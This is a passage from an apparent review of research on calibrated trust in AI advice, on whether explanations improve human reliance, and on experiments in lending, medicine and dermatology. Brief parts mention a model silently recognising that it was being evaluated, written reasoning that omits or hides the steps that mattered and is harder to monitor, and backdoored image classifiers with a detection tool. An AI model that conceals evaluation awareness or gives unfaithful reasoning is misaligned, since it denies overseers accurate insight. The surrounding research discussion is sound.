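Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning with one of two older language models, GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. In the 2,199 pairs of answers they analysed, workers were right 61.2% of the time alone and 82.4% with AI. The workers gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight an ideal reasoner would have.

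This caution did not protect the workers from double counting, because they shared little evidence with the models. Kong and colleagues estimate that workers already had about 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of Llama's, far below the half at which harm becomes possible. The data also ruled out that workers ignored the overlap completely, but could not show how aware of it they were. Undertrust could therefore still protect people in theory, but this experiment did not demonstrate that it does.

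The workers paired with GPT-4o would have done better if they had followed it more often. Together they were right 85.1% of the time, while GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that, when a worker and GPT-4o disagreed, chose whichever answer was more likely to be right. The rule chose GPT-4o's answer in about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers, and raised accuracy to 87.7%. That gain probably overstates what better-calibrated workers could achieve, because the rule used the model's success rate on each question over as many as 50 attempts, which no worker could have known.

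With Llama, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. Kong and colleagues think this is because the workers could read Llama's answer and judge its reasoning, while the rule used only the worker's confidence and the model's success rate. For the weaker model, then, judging the particular answer seems to have helped more than having the right general level of trust.

### Decisions that have no right answer

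All these standards are based on the assumption that the advice is either right or wrong. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that this assumption makes calibrated trust a poor general goal. They use "bidirectional alignment" to mean, roughly, that a person and an AI system work out together what the person is trying to achieve and what is uncertain about it.

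Benk and Sokol imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. But the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker followed correct advice, and the decision still turned out badly. The hiker could also have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or called someone with more experience. Accepting a recommendation, which Benk and Sokol call delegating, is only one way to deal with uncertainty. An experiment that records only whether people accept advice leaves out the others.

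Trust calibration suits small-world problems, in which the options and possible outcomes are known. In large-world problems, some of these are unknown or unknowable, so there may be no correct answer against which to judge the AI's advice. People also often work out what they want while deciding, and the AI may influence what they come to want, which changes the standard for judging its advice.

The loan officer's work is partly like this. The system predicts whether the applicant will default, but the officer could offer a smaller loan or ask for a guarantor. If the officer lends half the amount and the applicant repays it comfortably, neither RAIR nor RSR covers the decision. Raees and Papangelis make the related criticism that most existing research uses tasks with a fixed right answer and a choice between accepting and rejecting the advice. They note that generative AI output often has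 no single right answer and needs other measures, which researchers have hardly begun to develop.

Jacovi and Miller's idea of a contract answers part of the criticism. The hiker had good reason to trust the tool to find the shorter path, but no reason to trust it to find the safer one. If the hiker took its advice as a judgment about safety, that was a failure of specificity, which existing theory can describe.

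Lee and See's account also differs from the one Benk and Sokol criticise. Lee and See think trust matters less in stable, well-structured settings and guides reliance most when a system is too complex to understand fully and no procedure anticipated the situation. That sounds more like the hiker's situation than a laboratory task. Benk and Sokol could reply that trust may help in such a situation, but that nobody can calibrate it without knowing how capable the system is. This seems right, so their argument counts more against calibration as a measurable target than against trust.

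Their proposed alternative also raises the problem of trust. They want AI systems to help people set goals, find options and choose a way of deciding. A suggestion to wait for the fog to clear, for example, may be good or bad advice, and the hiker still has to decide how much weight to give it.

Benk and Sokol object to using trust as a general-purpose standard, but they say explicitly that they do not consider it irrelevant, which is a more moderate position than their title suggests. Their conceptual argument and invented example show that calibrated trust leaves out much of what makes a decision good, but not that pursuing it makes decisions worse. They would prefer to judge a decision by whether the person framed it in a way that reflected their goals and chose a suitable strategy, but they admit that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice successful after a head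 injury.

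## The argument that explanations support appropriate trust

A loan officer who knows only a system's average accuracy cannot tell which of its predictions are wrong. An explanation seems to provide the missing information because it concerns a single prediction. If the officer can see why the system predicts that an applicant will default, perhaps the officer can also tell when to disbelieve it.

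The idea is older than today's AI systems. Lee and See wrote in 2004 that operators tend to trust automation if they can understand its algorithms and the algorithms seem capable of doing the job in the current situation. This predicts how much people trust automation, but someone can understand an algorithm, find it sensible and still trust it too much. They were more cautious about whether such trust would be appropriate, writing only that information about a system's performance, process and purpose "may" improve calibration, resolution and specificity.

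DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, made appropriate trust an explicit goal of its Explainable AI programme, launched in May 2017. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe the aim as AI systems that users can "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage". Eleven teams developed systems, and another studied the psychology of explanation. The intended user was someone who depends on a system's outputs, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of its recommendations to pursue.

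The psychology team proposed a model of how explanations should work. An explanation contributes to the user's mental model, which is their idea of how the system behaves. The mental model and the system's recommendation then affect how well the user does the task, and all of this contributes to trust, which may or may not be appropriate. DARPA planned to measure each part separately, along with users' satisfaction, which was sensible because people can like an explanation without learning anything from it.

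About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Turek's 2021 DARPA presentation, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, lists the main lessons. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations could improve performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need them, and they helped more when the AI was wrong. But the effort of interpreting them could also worsen performance. The presentation gives no effect sizes for these lessons, so it is hard to know how far to rely on them.

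### Five premises

Neither Lee and See nor DARPA set the argument out step by step, but it seems to need five premises:

1. The explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes the process that really produced the output.
2. The user reads the explanation and understands it.
3. Explanations of right outputs differ from explanations of wrong ones in a way the user can detect.
4. The user's trust rises or falls to match.
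5. The user's reliance follows their trust.

If each premise held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in about 33% of cases (0.8⁵). Explanations may help more often than that, because an explanation can help even when one of the premises fails.

### Whether the explanation is faithful

Faithfulness is easiest to achieve with simple models, because their weights describe the whole calculation. Explanations of large neural networks are usually approximations that software produces afterwards, which researchers call post-hoc explanations.

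In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collect evidence that these approximations can be badly wrong. In one test they cite, researchers replaced an image classifier's learned parameters with random ones. Some methods for highlighting the important parts of an image still produced similar highlights, so those highlights cannot have depended much on what the classifier had learned. In another example, a method gave almost the same explanation for why a classifier would label a picture of a dog "husky" as for why it would label it "flute".

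Even a faithful explanation describes the model, not the borrower. Afroogh and colleagues give the example of a loan model that uses age only to correct its other inputs. Suppose savings predict repayment only relative to what is normal for the applicant's age. The model would subtract the normal figure from the applicant's savings, and age could then rank high in a feature-importance list even if older and younger applicants default equally often. A loan officer who saw the list might well conclude that age itself makes someone a worse risk.

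The explanations that language models write can also be unfaithful. Afroogh and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues, who argue that the step-by-step reasoning a model writes often does not reflect how it reached its answer.

The problem may be getting worse. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither finding shows how often written reasoning misleads people in ordinary use. But if a model can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, any reasoning it does write may omit the steps that mattered.

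Anthropic researchers have also looked for omissions by examining a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must contain much of the information in the activations. When the researchers applied this method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the descriptions indicated that the model recognised it was being evaluated, although its output never mentioned this.

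The researchers had to support these cases with independent methods because the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. The cases are good evidence that a model's output can omit relevant information, but they don't establish whether the omitted information changed a particular answer.

Researchers do not seem close to fully explaining how a large model reaches its answers. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from focusing mainly on fully understanding neural networks towards work with nearer-term uses in safety. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar move at Google DeepMind. The first premise is therefore reasonable for explanations of simple models but doubtful for the fluent explanations most people now see.

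### Whether anyone reads and understands it

An officer who spends three minutes reading each of 40 explanations needs two hours, and if the explanations rarely change a decision, skipping them is reasonable.

People may also react to an explanation without weighing its content. Afroogh and colleagues quote a study in which people took explanations as "a general signal of competence", so just having an explanation could increase trust and overreliance. In another study they cite, people's trust was about the same whether the explanations were genuine or placebos with no useful information. For the loan officer, a placebo might read, "The system predicts default because its analysis of the applicant's data indicates default."

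This reaction makes some sense, because a colleague who can give reasons for a decision has often thought about it more than one who cannot. But when software attaches an explanation to every output, the presence of an explanation is no evidence that any particular output is right.

Even trained professionals can misread the charts that explanation tools produce, or trust them too much, according to research by Kaur and colleagues that Afroogh and colleagues cite.

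This premise also conflicts with the first. Afroogh and colleagues describe a paradox in which an explanation of a complex model is either too complicated to understand or too simple to be faithful. The conflict is real, but "paradox" overstates it, because a short explanation can be accurate about one thing the officer needs to know, such as whether the system used the missed payment, and leave out everything else.

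People can also come to understand a system quite well. In a DARPA study of collapsed lungs, software chose example images to teach radiologists how an algorithm classified scans. The radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could diagnose the condition. This supports the second premise, but it also shows that understanding is not enough, because a radiologist who correctly predicts that the algorithm will report a collapsed lung still has to decide whether the lung has collapsed.

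### Whether it separates right outputs from wrong ones

Suppose the loan system is right about 80 of every 100 applicants, and the officer finds its explanation convincing for 90% of the right predictions. How much the officer learns from a convincing explanation depends on how many of the wrong predictions also come with one.

| Wrong predictions with a convincing explanation | Chance that the prediction is right if the explanation is convincing | Chance that it is right if the explanation is unconvincing |
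|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72 ÷ 88 = 82% | 8 ÷ 12 = 67% |
| 20% | 72 ÷ 76 = 95% | 8 ÷ 24 = 33% |

In the first row, the officer learns very little. Even a prediction with an unconvincing explanation is right two times in three, so the officer should not reject it for that reason alone. In the second row, an unconvincing explanation is a good reason to override the system. An explanation can be faithful and clear in both rows.

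*In Search of Verifiability*, by Fok and Daniel Weld, argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. An improvement here means that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. The paper's main example is an AI that says whether there is a path through a maze. If it only answers yes, the person must either trust the answer or solve the maze. If it also highlights a path, the person can check whether that path crosses a wall.

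Suppose a person takes two minutes to solve a maze and ten seconds to check a highlighted path. The AI highlights a path in each of 100 mazes, and 80 of the paths are valid. Checking them all takes 1,000 seconds, and solving the 20 mazes with invalid paths takes 2,400 seconds, so the work takes about 57 minutes instead of 200. The person catches every invalid path without knowing how the AI found any of them.

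An explanation may let people verify an AI's answer only in part. A valid path proves that the maze has a solution, but an invalid path does not prove that it has none. How much people can verify also depends on the question. If the AI must name the nearest of three exits, a path to the exit it recommends does not show that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld conjecture, but did not test, that this explanation would not help enough, whereas showing the shortest path to each exit would.

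Feature weights for a forecast, by contrast, do not let a user verify the forecast. In the earlier loan example, the officer can confirm that the applicant has debts and missed a payment, but this does not confirm that the applicant will default. Two applicants with identical files would also get the same weights even if one later defaulted and the other repaid, so the officer cannot tell from the weights which prediction is wrong.

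Whether an explanation format helps readers check an AI system's answer depends on the question. If the system answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can check the answer by reading one line. If it calls a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the highlighted words may be accurate even if the reviewer hated the film.

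Fok and Weld identify two common ways for explanations to mislead. A system may give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, as with the film review, or a bad reason for a right one. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of news verification in which 25% of GPT-4's explanations gave incorrect reasons for correct labels. A reader who rejected every answer with a bad reason would have rejected those correct labels. Judging whether the reasons were informative would also require knowing how often wrong labels came with bad reasons.

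To support their thesis, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from published experiments. In 21 of them, the explanations did not allow verification, and people using the AI did not outperform both people alone and the AI alone. In five, the explanations allowed verification, and people using the AI outperformed both. In the other three, people using the AI also outperformed both, but they did so even when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

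The pattern fits the thesis perfectly, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because Fok and Weld judged for themselves which explanations allowed verification, in studies whose results were already known. The studies also used different tasks, and the task may matter more than the explanation. For example, anyone can check a path through a maze, but it is impossible to check today whether a defendant will reoffend next year. Fok and Weld largely accept this, since they think most tasks do not allow easy verification with any kind of explanation.

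Their thesis is also close to a truism, as they partly acknowledge. If verification is a matter of degree, as they say, then the thesis is that explanations help people recognise right answers to the extent that they do. It is still a useful correction, because designers who focus on describing the model's process can easily neglect whether a user could check its answer.

It also weakens the first premise. Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it lets a person verify the answer. If one program decided that the maze had a solution and a different program drew the path, the drawing would be unfaithful to the first program's process, but the person could still check the path. A faithful list of the thousands of weights in a large linear model would not help the person check the model's answer.

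### Whether trust and reliance follow

Suppose an explanation shows that the system counts a farmer's months without income as a sign of trouble. The officer should then trust the system less, but only when it assesses farmers. If the officer trusts it less for all applicants, they will start to reject good advice about salaried ones.

Trust does not reliably adjust this precisely. Fok and Weld point out that people may treat an explanation that matches their intuitions as confirmation and explain away one that conflicts with them. This tendency keeps trust too high. Afroogh and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, in which people lost trust in a system after minor errors, however well it explained them. Such aversion can push trust too low. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports an experiment in which one-sided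 explanations made people accept more answers to hard science and maths questions, both correct and incorrect.

The fifth premise is weak for the reasons already given. People with more trust in automation rely on it only slightly more than others do, although a change in one person's trust can change what that person does.

An explanation can also improve reliance without changing trust. Someone who sees the highlighted path cross a wall will reject the answer, whatever they think of the AI in general. The argument therefore needs its fourth and fifth premises only if the aim is to improve reliance by changing trust. Good reliance on a particular output depends much more on the second and third premises, that the user takes in the explanation and that the explanation reveals something about whether the output is right.

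### What else explanations are for

Defenders of explainable AI can concede much of this and still argue that explanations have purposes other than helping with single decisions. Turek's presentation distinguishes end users from developers, who use explanations to modify a system, and from regulators, who need to know whether the system's decisions meet legal requirements.

The clearest successes are in debugging. DARPA's programme produced a tool for finding poisoned image classifiers, which an attacker has trained to give wrong answers whenever a hidden trigger appears in a picture. The tool generates altered images that show what the trigger might be, and the user tests these possibilities on the classifier. As of September 2020, a person using this tool did better than automated detection systems alone.

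Another DARPA project, Guided Zoom, compared the evidence behind a classifier's prediction with the evidence the classifier had used in training, and corrected some of its mistakes. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. The software used the explanation, and no person needed to read it.

These successes do not carry over easily to the loan officer. A developer can treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test it by changing the input and running the model again, and can also look for a pattern across thousands of cases. The officer usually has only one applicant to assess and no way to run such a test.

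Explanations can also help people contest decisions. Suppose the system's main reason for rejecting an applicant is debt equal to 40% of a year's income, but the bank's file still lists a loan the applicant has already repaid. The applicant can spot the mistake immediately, even if the officer could not. Fok and Weld mention the "right to explanation" in the European Union's data protection law, which concerns automated decisions that significantly affect people.

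Faithfulness becomes essential again for contestation and accountability. If the system actually rejected the applicant because of their postcode, correcting the debt would not change the decision. Afroogh and colleagues cite a case in which an explanation suggested that a criminal justice model depended on race, when it more likely depended on age, which was correlated with race in the data. An auditor who believed the explanation would have investigated the wrong problem. An unfaithful explanation could also hide real discrimination.

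Another defence, which Fok and Weld accept, is that faithful explanations may help people build a better picture of a system's abilities over time. An officer who sees fifty explanations may notice how the system treats irregular incomes, and so learn to be careful with its predictions about farmers. This could improve reliance even if no single explanation verified a prediction, and a short experiment could miss the improvement. But if the bank had the data, the officer could learn this more directly from a table of the system's accuracy for farmers and salaried applicants.

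### Whether calibration is a false assumption

Afroogh and colleagues reject the original argument outright. The fifth of the five false assumptions they attribute to explainable AI is that explanations can calibrate users' trust. Although their title suggests a broader claim, they discuss only post-hoc explanations of complex systems that are meant to build or calibrate users' trust, and leave out models simple enough to understand directly. They accept that explanation methods are useful for debugging.

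Their main evidence for the fifth point is the study in which people took explanations as a sign of competence. In the same study, when the AI was wrong, people did best under the conditions they liked and trusted least. That result is worrying, but it concerns only wrong advice, and any condition that makes people reject more advice will tend to improve their results in those cases. Judging calibration also requires knowing what people did when the AI was right.

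Afroogh and colleagues also cite a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. Advice and explanations from a biased AI system lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. This is good evidence that explanations can fail to protect people from bad advice, but it does not show that the explanations lowered accuracy, because the figure includes the effect of the biased advice.

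Afroogh and colleagues also cite evidence against a different claim, that explanations are necessary for trust or always increase it. In some studies, people accepted AI systems without understanding them. In others, detailed explanations reduced trust by alerting users to a system's limitations. But a user who trusts a system less after learning about its limitations may be better calibrated, and Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge that such a result can count as a success.

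They add a logical argument, which is not convincing. A post-hoc explanation is a second model that approximates the first. If the approximation is complete and faithful, the first model is no longer a black box and needs no explanation. If it is incomplete, somebody needs a third model to explain how the second relates to the first, then a fourth, and so on without end. But in the first case, the explanation has worked. In the second, an incomplete explanation can be checked without another model. A road map leaves out most of the landscape, yet drivers can find out whether it is accurate by using it. A developer can likewise test a partial explanation by changing the input and watching the output.

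Their evidence therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. Adding an explanation to an output does not guarantee that trust will be calibrated, and designers should not assume that it will. But the maze shows that some explanations do help people tell right outputs from wrong ones. Afroogh and colleagues themselves suggest that calibration is possible if the system makes users engage, for example by asking them why its recommendation might be wrong.

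Instead of explanations for users, they recommend that qualified experts test AI systems and certify the results. They compare this with acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have used safely for decades without fully understanding how it works. Certification would be a better basis for general trust than a fluent explanation that may not be faithful to the system's reasoning. It would not be enough, though, because the officer could not tell from a certificate of average accuracy which predictions to reject.

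## Experiments with explanations of decision aids

Researchers tested explanations of automated aids well before DARPA's programme. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) showed students slides of terrain and asked whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid also gave an answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but after watching it make mistakes they distrusted it, even when it was reliable. Those who learned why the aid might err trusted it more and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

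This explanation was about the aid in general, so it gave students a reason to forgive a mistake but no way to identify which slide the aid had got wrong.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested explanations of an AI system's individual answers. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test, with help from a system about as accurate as they were. People with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. The explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

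In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found a case in which explanations helped. Across five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. The researchers argued that people decide whether checking the advice is worth the effort, and therefore varied the effort and the reward. According to *A review on artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of fractures*, overreliance fell when the explanation was simpler than the task, or when people earned money for right answers. An explanation as complex as the task did not help.

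The earlier maze example shows why both effort and reward matter. Suppose the participant values time at 6 cents a minute, earns 20 cents for each right answer and knows that the AI is wrong about one maze in five. Solving a maze takes two minutes, which costs 12 cents, but earns only 4 cents more on average than accepting the AI's answer, so the participant should accept it. If the AI highlights a path, the participant should check it, because the ten-second check costs only 1 cent. When the path is invalid, it is worth spending 12 cents' worth of time solving the maze to earn 20 cents. With a reward of $1, solving every maze would be worthwhile even without a highlighted path.

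### Effects on trust

Most researchers studying explanations have tested whether they increase trust. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it, so explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. They call this correlation moderate in their abstract, but it is weak on the scale they use, which classifies correlations between 0.1 and 0.3 as weak.

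The studies' results also varied more than chance would explain. Based on the spread that Atf and Lewis report, the true correlation in most settings is probably between zero and about 0.37, so the average is a poor estimate for any particular system.

Even a strong correlation would not show that people's trust was deserved, because the analysis did not compare trust with each system's performance. An explanation could raise two people's trust equally, improving one person's calibration and worsening the other's.

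Individual experiments can show much larger rises. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), participants made 15 loan decisions with help from each of the AI systems, which differed in quality. Average trust on a five-point scale was 2.98 without explanations, 3.51 with basic ones and 4.22 with interactive ones. Explanations affected novices most, while experts' trust matched the quality of the systems. If success were measured only by the rise in trust, explanations would seem to work best for novices, who were least able to judge them.

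With explanations, professionals may also come to trust an AI system more than themselves. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings. On average, they rated their trust in an AI system at 7.3 without explanations and 8.8 with them, compared with 8.4 for their own manual work. Several wrote that explanations had settled cases they were unsure about. The researchers concluded that at least one participant's trust was misplaced, because that person performed poorly.

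The evidence from clinicians is mixed. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a systematic review, found that explanations were associated with higher trust in four of seven medical imaging studies. Two others found little or no effect, and one was unclear. Some of the favourable evidence is only clinicians' opinion about their own trust. In one study, 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust, but people don't always know what changed their minds.

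A better test would compare trust with performance case by case. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment of this kind. Lay participants received one of five introductions to an AI system that classifies skin lesions, each disclosing different information about the system's limits and track record. For each of 15 predictions, participants then rated their trust and estimated the prediction's quality. They earned a bonus for accurate estimates, which gave them a reason not to exaggerate their trust or doubts. The researchers also varied how well the AI performed on the cases participants saw, so that they could check whether trust followed performance.

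### What the review of reliance covers

Raees and Papangelis list feature-based and example-based explanations as having no effect on appropriate reliance. They cite only four of their 22 papers for this conclusion, although by their count 11 of the experiments used feature-based explanations and six used example-based ones. They also sort results into positive, negative and no effect without combining effect sizes, so a small experiment that missed a modest benefit could count as evidence of no effect.

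Their positive list does include one kind of explanation, the deductive kind, which states a general rule and applies it to the case. For the loan applicant, it might read, "People who owe more than 35% of a year's income and have missed a payment usually default. This applicant owes 40% and missed one." An officer can ask whether the rule is sensible and whether the applicant fits it. But the positive result comes from a single paper, so it is suggestive but not established.

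The other positive entries include second opinions and cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice. None of these entries explains the AI's output. The negative entries are difficult tasks and a poor first impression of the system.

An explanation can also have a large effect on reliance without any effect on appropriate reliance. If it makes people follow both right and wrong advice more often, the two changes can cancel out in the overall result. To see whether this has happened, researchers have to report separately how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice.

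### Medical students choosing a medicine

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) did report them separately in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*. They gave 257 medical students in Wuhan 15 exam cases each, a total of 3,855 decisions. Each case described a patient and offered five medicines, one of which was right. Students divided 100 points among the medicines according to how likely they thought each was to be right, saw the AI's advice, and then divided the points again. They earned more for accurate answers, which also increased a donation to patients.

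The advice came from the language model GPT-4o, which was right 73.4% of the time. Working alone on similar questions, the students were right 61.7% of the time. Half of the students saw an explanation with the advice, which discussed cues in the case such as the patient's cholesterol results. The experiment also varied whether the AI recommended a single medicine or gave probabilities for its top two.

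Accuracy was measured as the average probability that students gave to the right medicine. Explanations raised it by 6.3 percentage points (from 87.4% to 93.7%) when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points (from 14.3% to 9.4%) when the AI was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, explanations improved accuracy by 3.3 points overall. Another draft of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, reports a gain of 4.3 points when the AI was right and a loss of 4.6 when it was wrong, for the same number of students and decisions. The sizes of the effects are therefore uncertain, but the directions are the same in both drafts.

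With the larger pair of figures, explanations would improve average accuracy for any AI that was right more than about 44% of the time, because 4.9 ÷ (6.3 + 4.9) = 0.44. This assumes that the two effects would stay the same whatever the AI's accuracy and that all errors are equally harmful. Even so, explanations can do well on a test of overall accuracy without helping people catch errors.

Separating the cases by the student's first answer makes the pattern clearer.

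| First answer | Advice | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The top two rows correspond only roughly to RAIR and RSR, the measures introduced earlier for accepting right advice and resisting wrong advice, because students spread probabilities across answers instead of picking one. The two figures add up to 110.3% without explanations and 109.7% with them. Students followed advice considerably more when it came with an explanation, but they were about equally bad at telling right advice from wrong with or without one.

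Khanna and colleagues reach a harsher conclusion, that explanations impaired students' ability to tell right advice from wrong. One of their measures supports this, because students revised their probabilities more after wrong advice than after right advice, and explanations widened that difference. A second measure does not support it. This measure is how accurate a student would have to believe the AI was for a given revision to make sense. Without explanations, this implied accuracy was 83.9% for right advice and 75.8% for wrong advice, a gap of 8.1 points. With explanations, the figures were 88.2% and 79.2%, a gap of 9.0 points. Explanations raised both figures by similar amounts, which looks more like a general increase in reliance than a reduced ability to tell right advice from wrong.

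Khanna and colleagues say that students treated explained AI as 15.2 points more accurate than it was. That figure applies to cases where the AI's advice was right. In those cases, students treated the AI as 10.9 points too accurate even without explanations, so the explanations added only 4.3 points.

Trust rose too, but only slightly. Before seeing the advice on each case, students predicted how much more certain it would make them. On a scale from 0 (learning nothing) to 1 (becoming completely certain), the average prediction was about 0.77 without explanations and 0.80 with them. These predictions measure an expectation, so they cover the belief in Lee and See's account of trust but not the feeling.

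Even among students who saw probabilities instead of a single recommendation, explanations lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong. The drop was 6.6 points with probabilities and 3.1 points with a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues conclude that explanations turn expressed uncertainty into false confidence, but the difference between these two drops could easily be due to chance, given the errors they report. When the AI was wrong, students who saw probabilities were also more accurate than those who saw a single recommendation, both without explanations (18.2% against 10.4%) and with them (11.6% against 7.3%). Probabilities therefore seem to have protected students somewhat against wrong advice, although explanations may have weakened that protection.

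### Judging a mole from a photograph

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of explanation in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten of them. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the areas that contributed most to the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a paragraph from a language model.

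The table shows how many percentage points each version added to or took from people's accuracy without AI.

| Shown with the prediction | All cases | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Language model's text | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Every explanation increased both the gain from right advice and the loss from wrong advice. The heat map made the least difference, changing each by less than one point compared with confidence alone. The text made the most difference, and the extra loss it caused when the AI was wrong was statistically significant.

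The similar images were unlikely to help people notice errors, because the system chose only images with the same diagnosis as its own prediction. If it wrongly predicted melanoma, the participant saw genuine melanomas that resembled the mole, which could only support the prediction. The loan officer in the earlier example saw two borrowers who had defaulted and one who had repaid, so those examples could count against the prediction.

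The average gain is also a poor measure of safety. AI help improved accuracy by 6.1 points overall and by 11.1 points on harmless moles. Half the photographs showed harmless moles and half showed melanomas, so accuracy on melanomas can have risen by only about one point. Participants mostly became better at recognizing harmless moles, which is useful, but missing a melanoma is far more serious than visiting a doctor unnecessarily.

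Xu and colleagues say that lay participants trusted explanations too much, but they inferred this from the participants' answers and confidence, so the experiment is evidence about reliance. A person who knows little about moles may follow a plausible explanation without much trust in the system that produced it.

### Pictures that show doctors where to look

Annotations on medical images have produced more encouraging results, though the main comparison behind the most recent headline doesn't fully support it. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in *The Lancet Digital Health* with 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians and trainees. Each looked for bleeding in 50 head CT scans, with no AI, with the AI's prediction alone, or with both the prediction and an annotated scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases.

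When the AI gave correct, annotated advice, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI. A clinician who diagnoses 70% of scans correctly alone would diagnose about 81% correctly with this help. But this comparison combines the effect of the annotations with the effect of being given the right answer, so measuring the annotations' contribution requires comparing annotated predictions with unannotated ones. For that comparison, Yesil reports only that clinicians, especially novices, found the annotated version more useful.

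Clinicians' results in the trial also suffered more from rejecting right advice than from following wrong advice. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* reports the same finding and appears to be an earlier account of the trial. Part of the reason is that an AI that is usually right gives clinicians more chances to reject right advice than to follow wrong advice. If the AI is right about 40 scans out of 50, a clinician who rejects a quarter of its right answers makes ten errors, as many as one who follows all ten of its wrong answers. An explanation that merely makes doctors follow advice more often could therefore improve their results, as it did for the medical students.

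*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, gives a cleaner estimate of the effect of explanations, because it compared explained AI with unexplained AI. Explanations raised dermatologists' accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, with melanomas and harmless moles weighted equally. The system explained its diagnoses in dermatologists' own terms. Eye-tracking suggested that the dermatologists worked harder on complex lesions and when they disagreed with the AI, so they do not seem to have accepted its answers automatically.

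*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* reports another experiment, in which ten sonographers estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Seeing the model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Explanations, which compared the image with typical examples, made them more confident but had no significant effect on trust or reliance. Some sonographers did worse with explanations than without, which an average can conceal. With only ten participants, the experiment could easily have missed an average effect.

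Some favourable results cannot show whether explanations protect people from errors, because any feature that makes people follow advice more often will look good in an experiment without wrong advice. For example, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, found that marks on X-rays helped physicians who were not radiologists when the advice was correct.

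### Why some explanations help and others do not

The difference is partly due to what the explanations show. An explanation can help people catch an error if it gives them something to check that bears on the answer, as the highlighted path does in a maze. A mark on a brain scan nearly does this. Finding the right spot in a stack of images is much of a radiologist's work, and once the spot is marked, the radiologist can judge whether it shows blood. A heat map over a photograph of a mole shows which part influenced the AI, but participants could already see the mole and must still decide whether that part looks cancerous.

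Even the AI's mark on a brain scan is only a partial check. It can help a radiologist confirm a bleed or dismiss a false alarm, but a bleed the AI misses has no mark, so the radiologist still has to search the rest of the scan.

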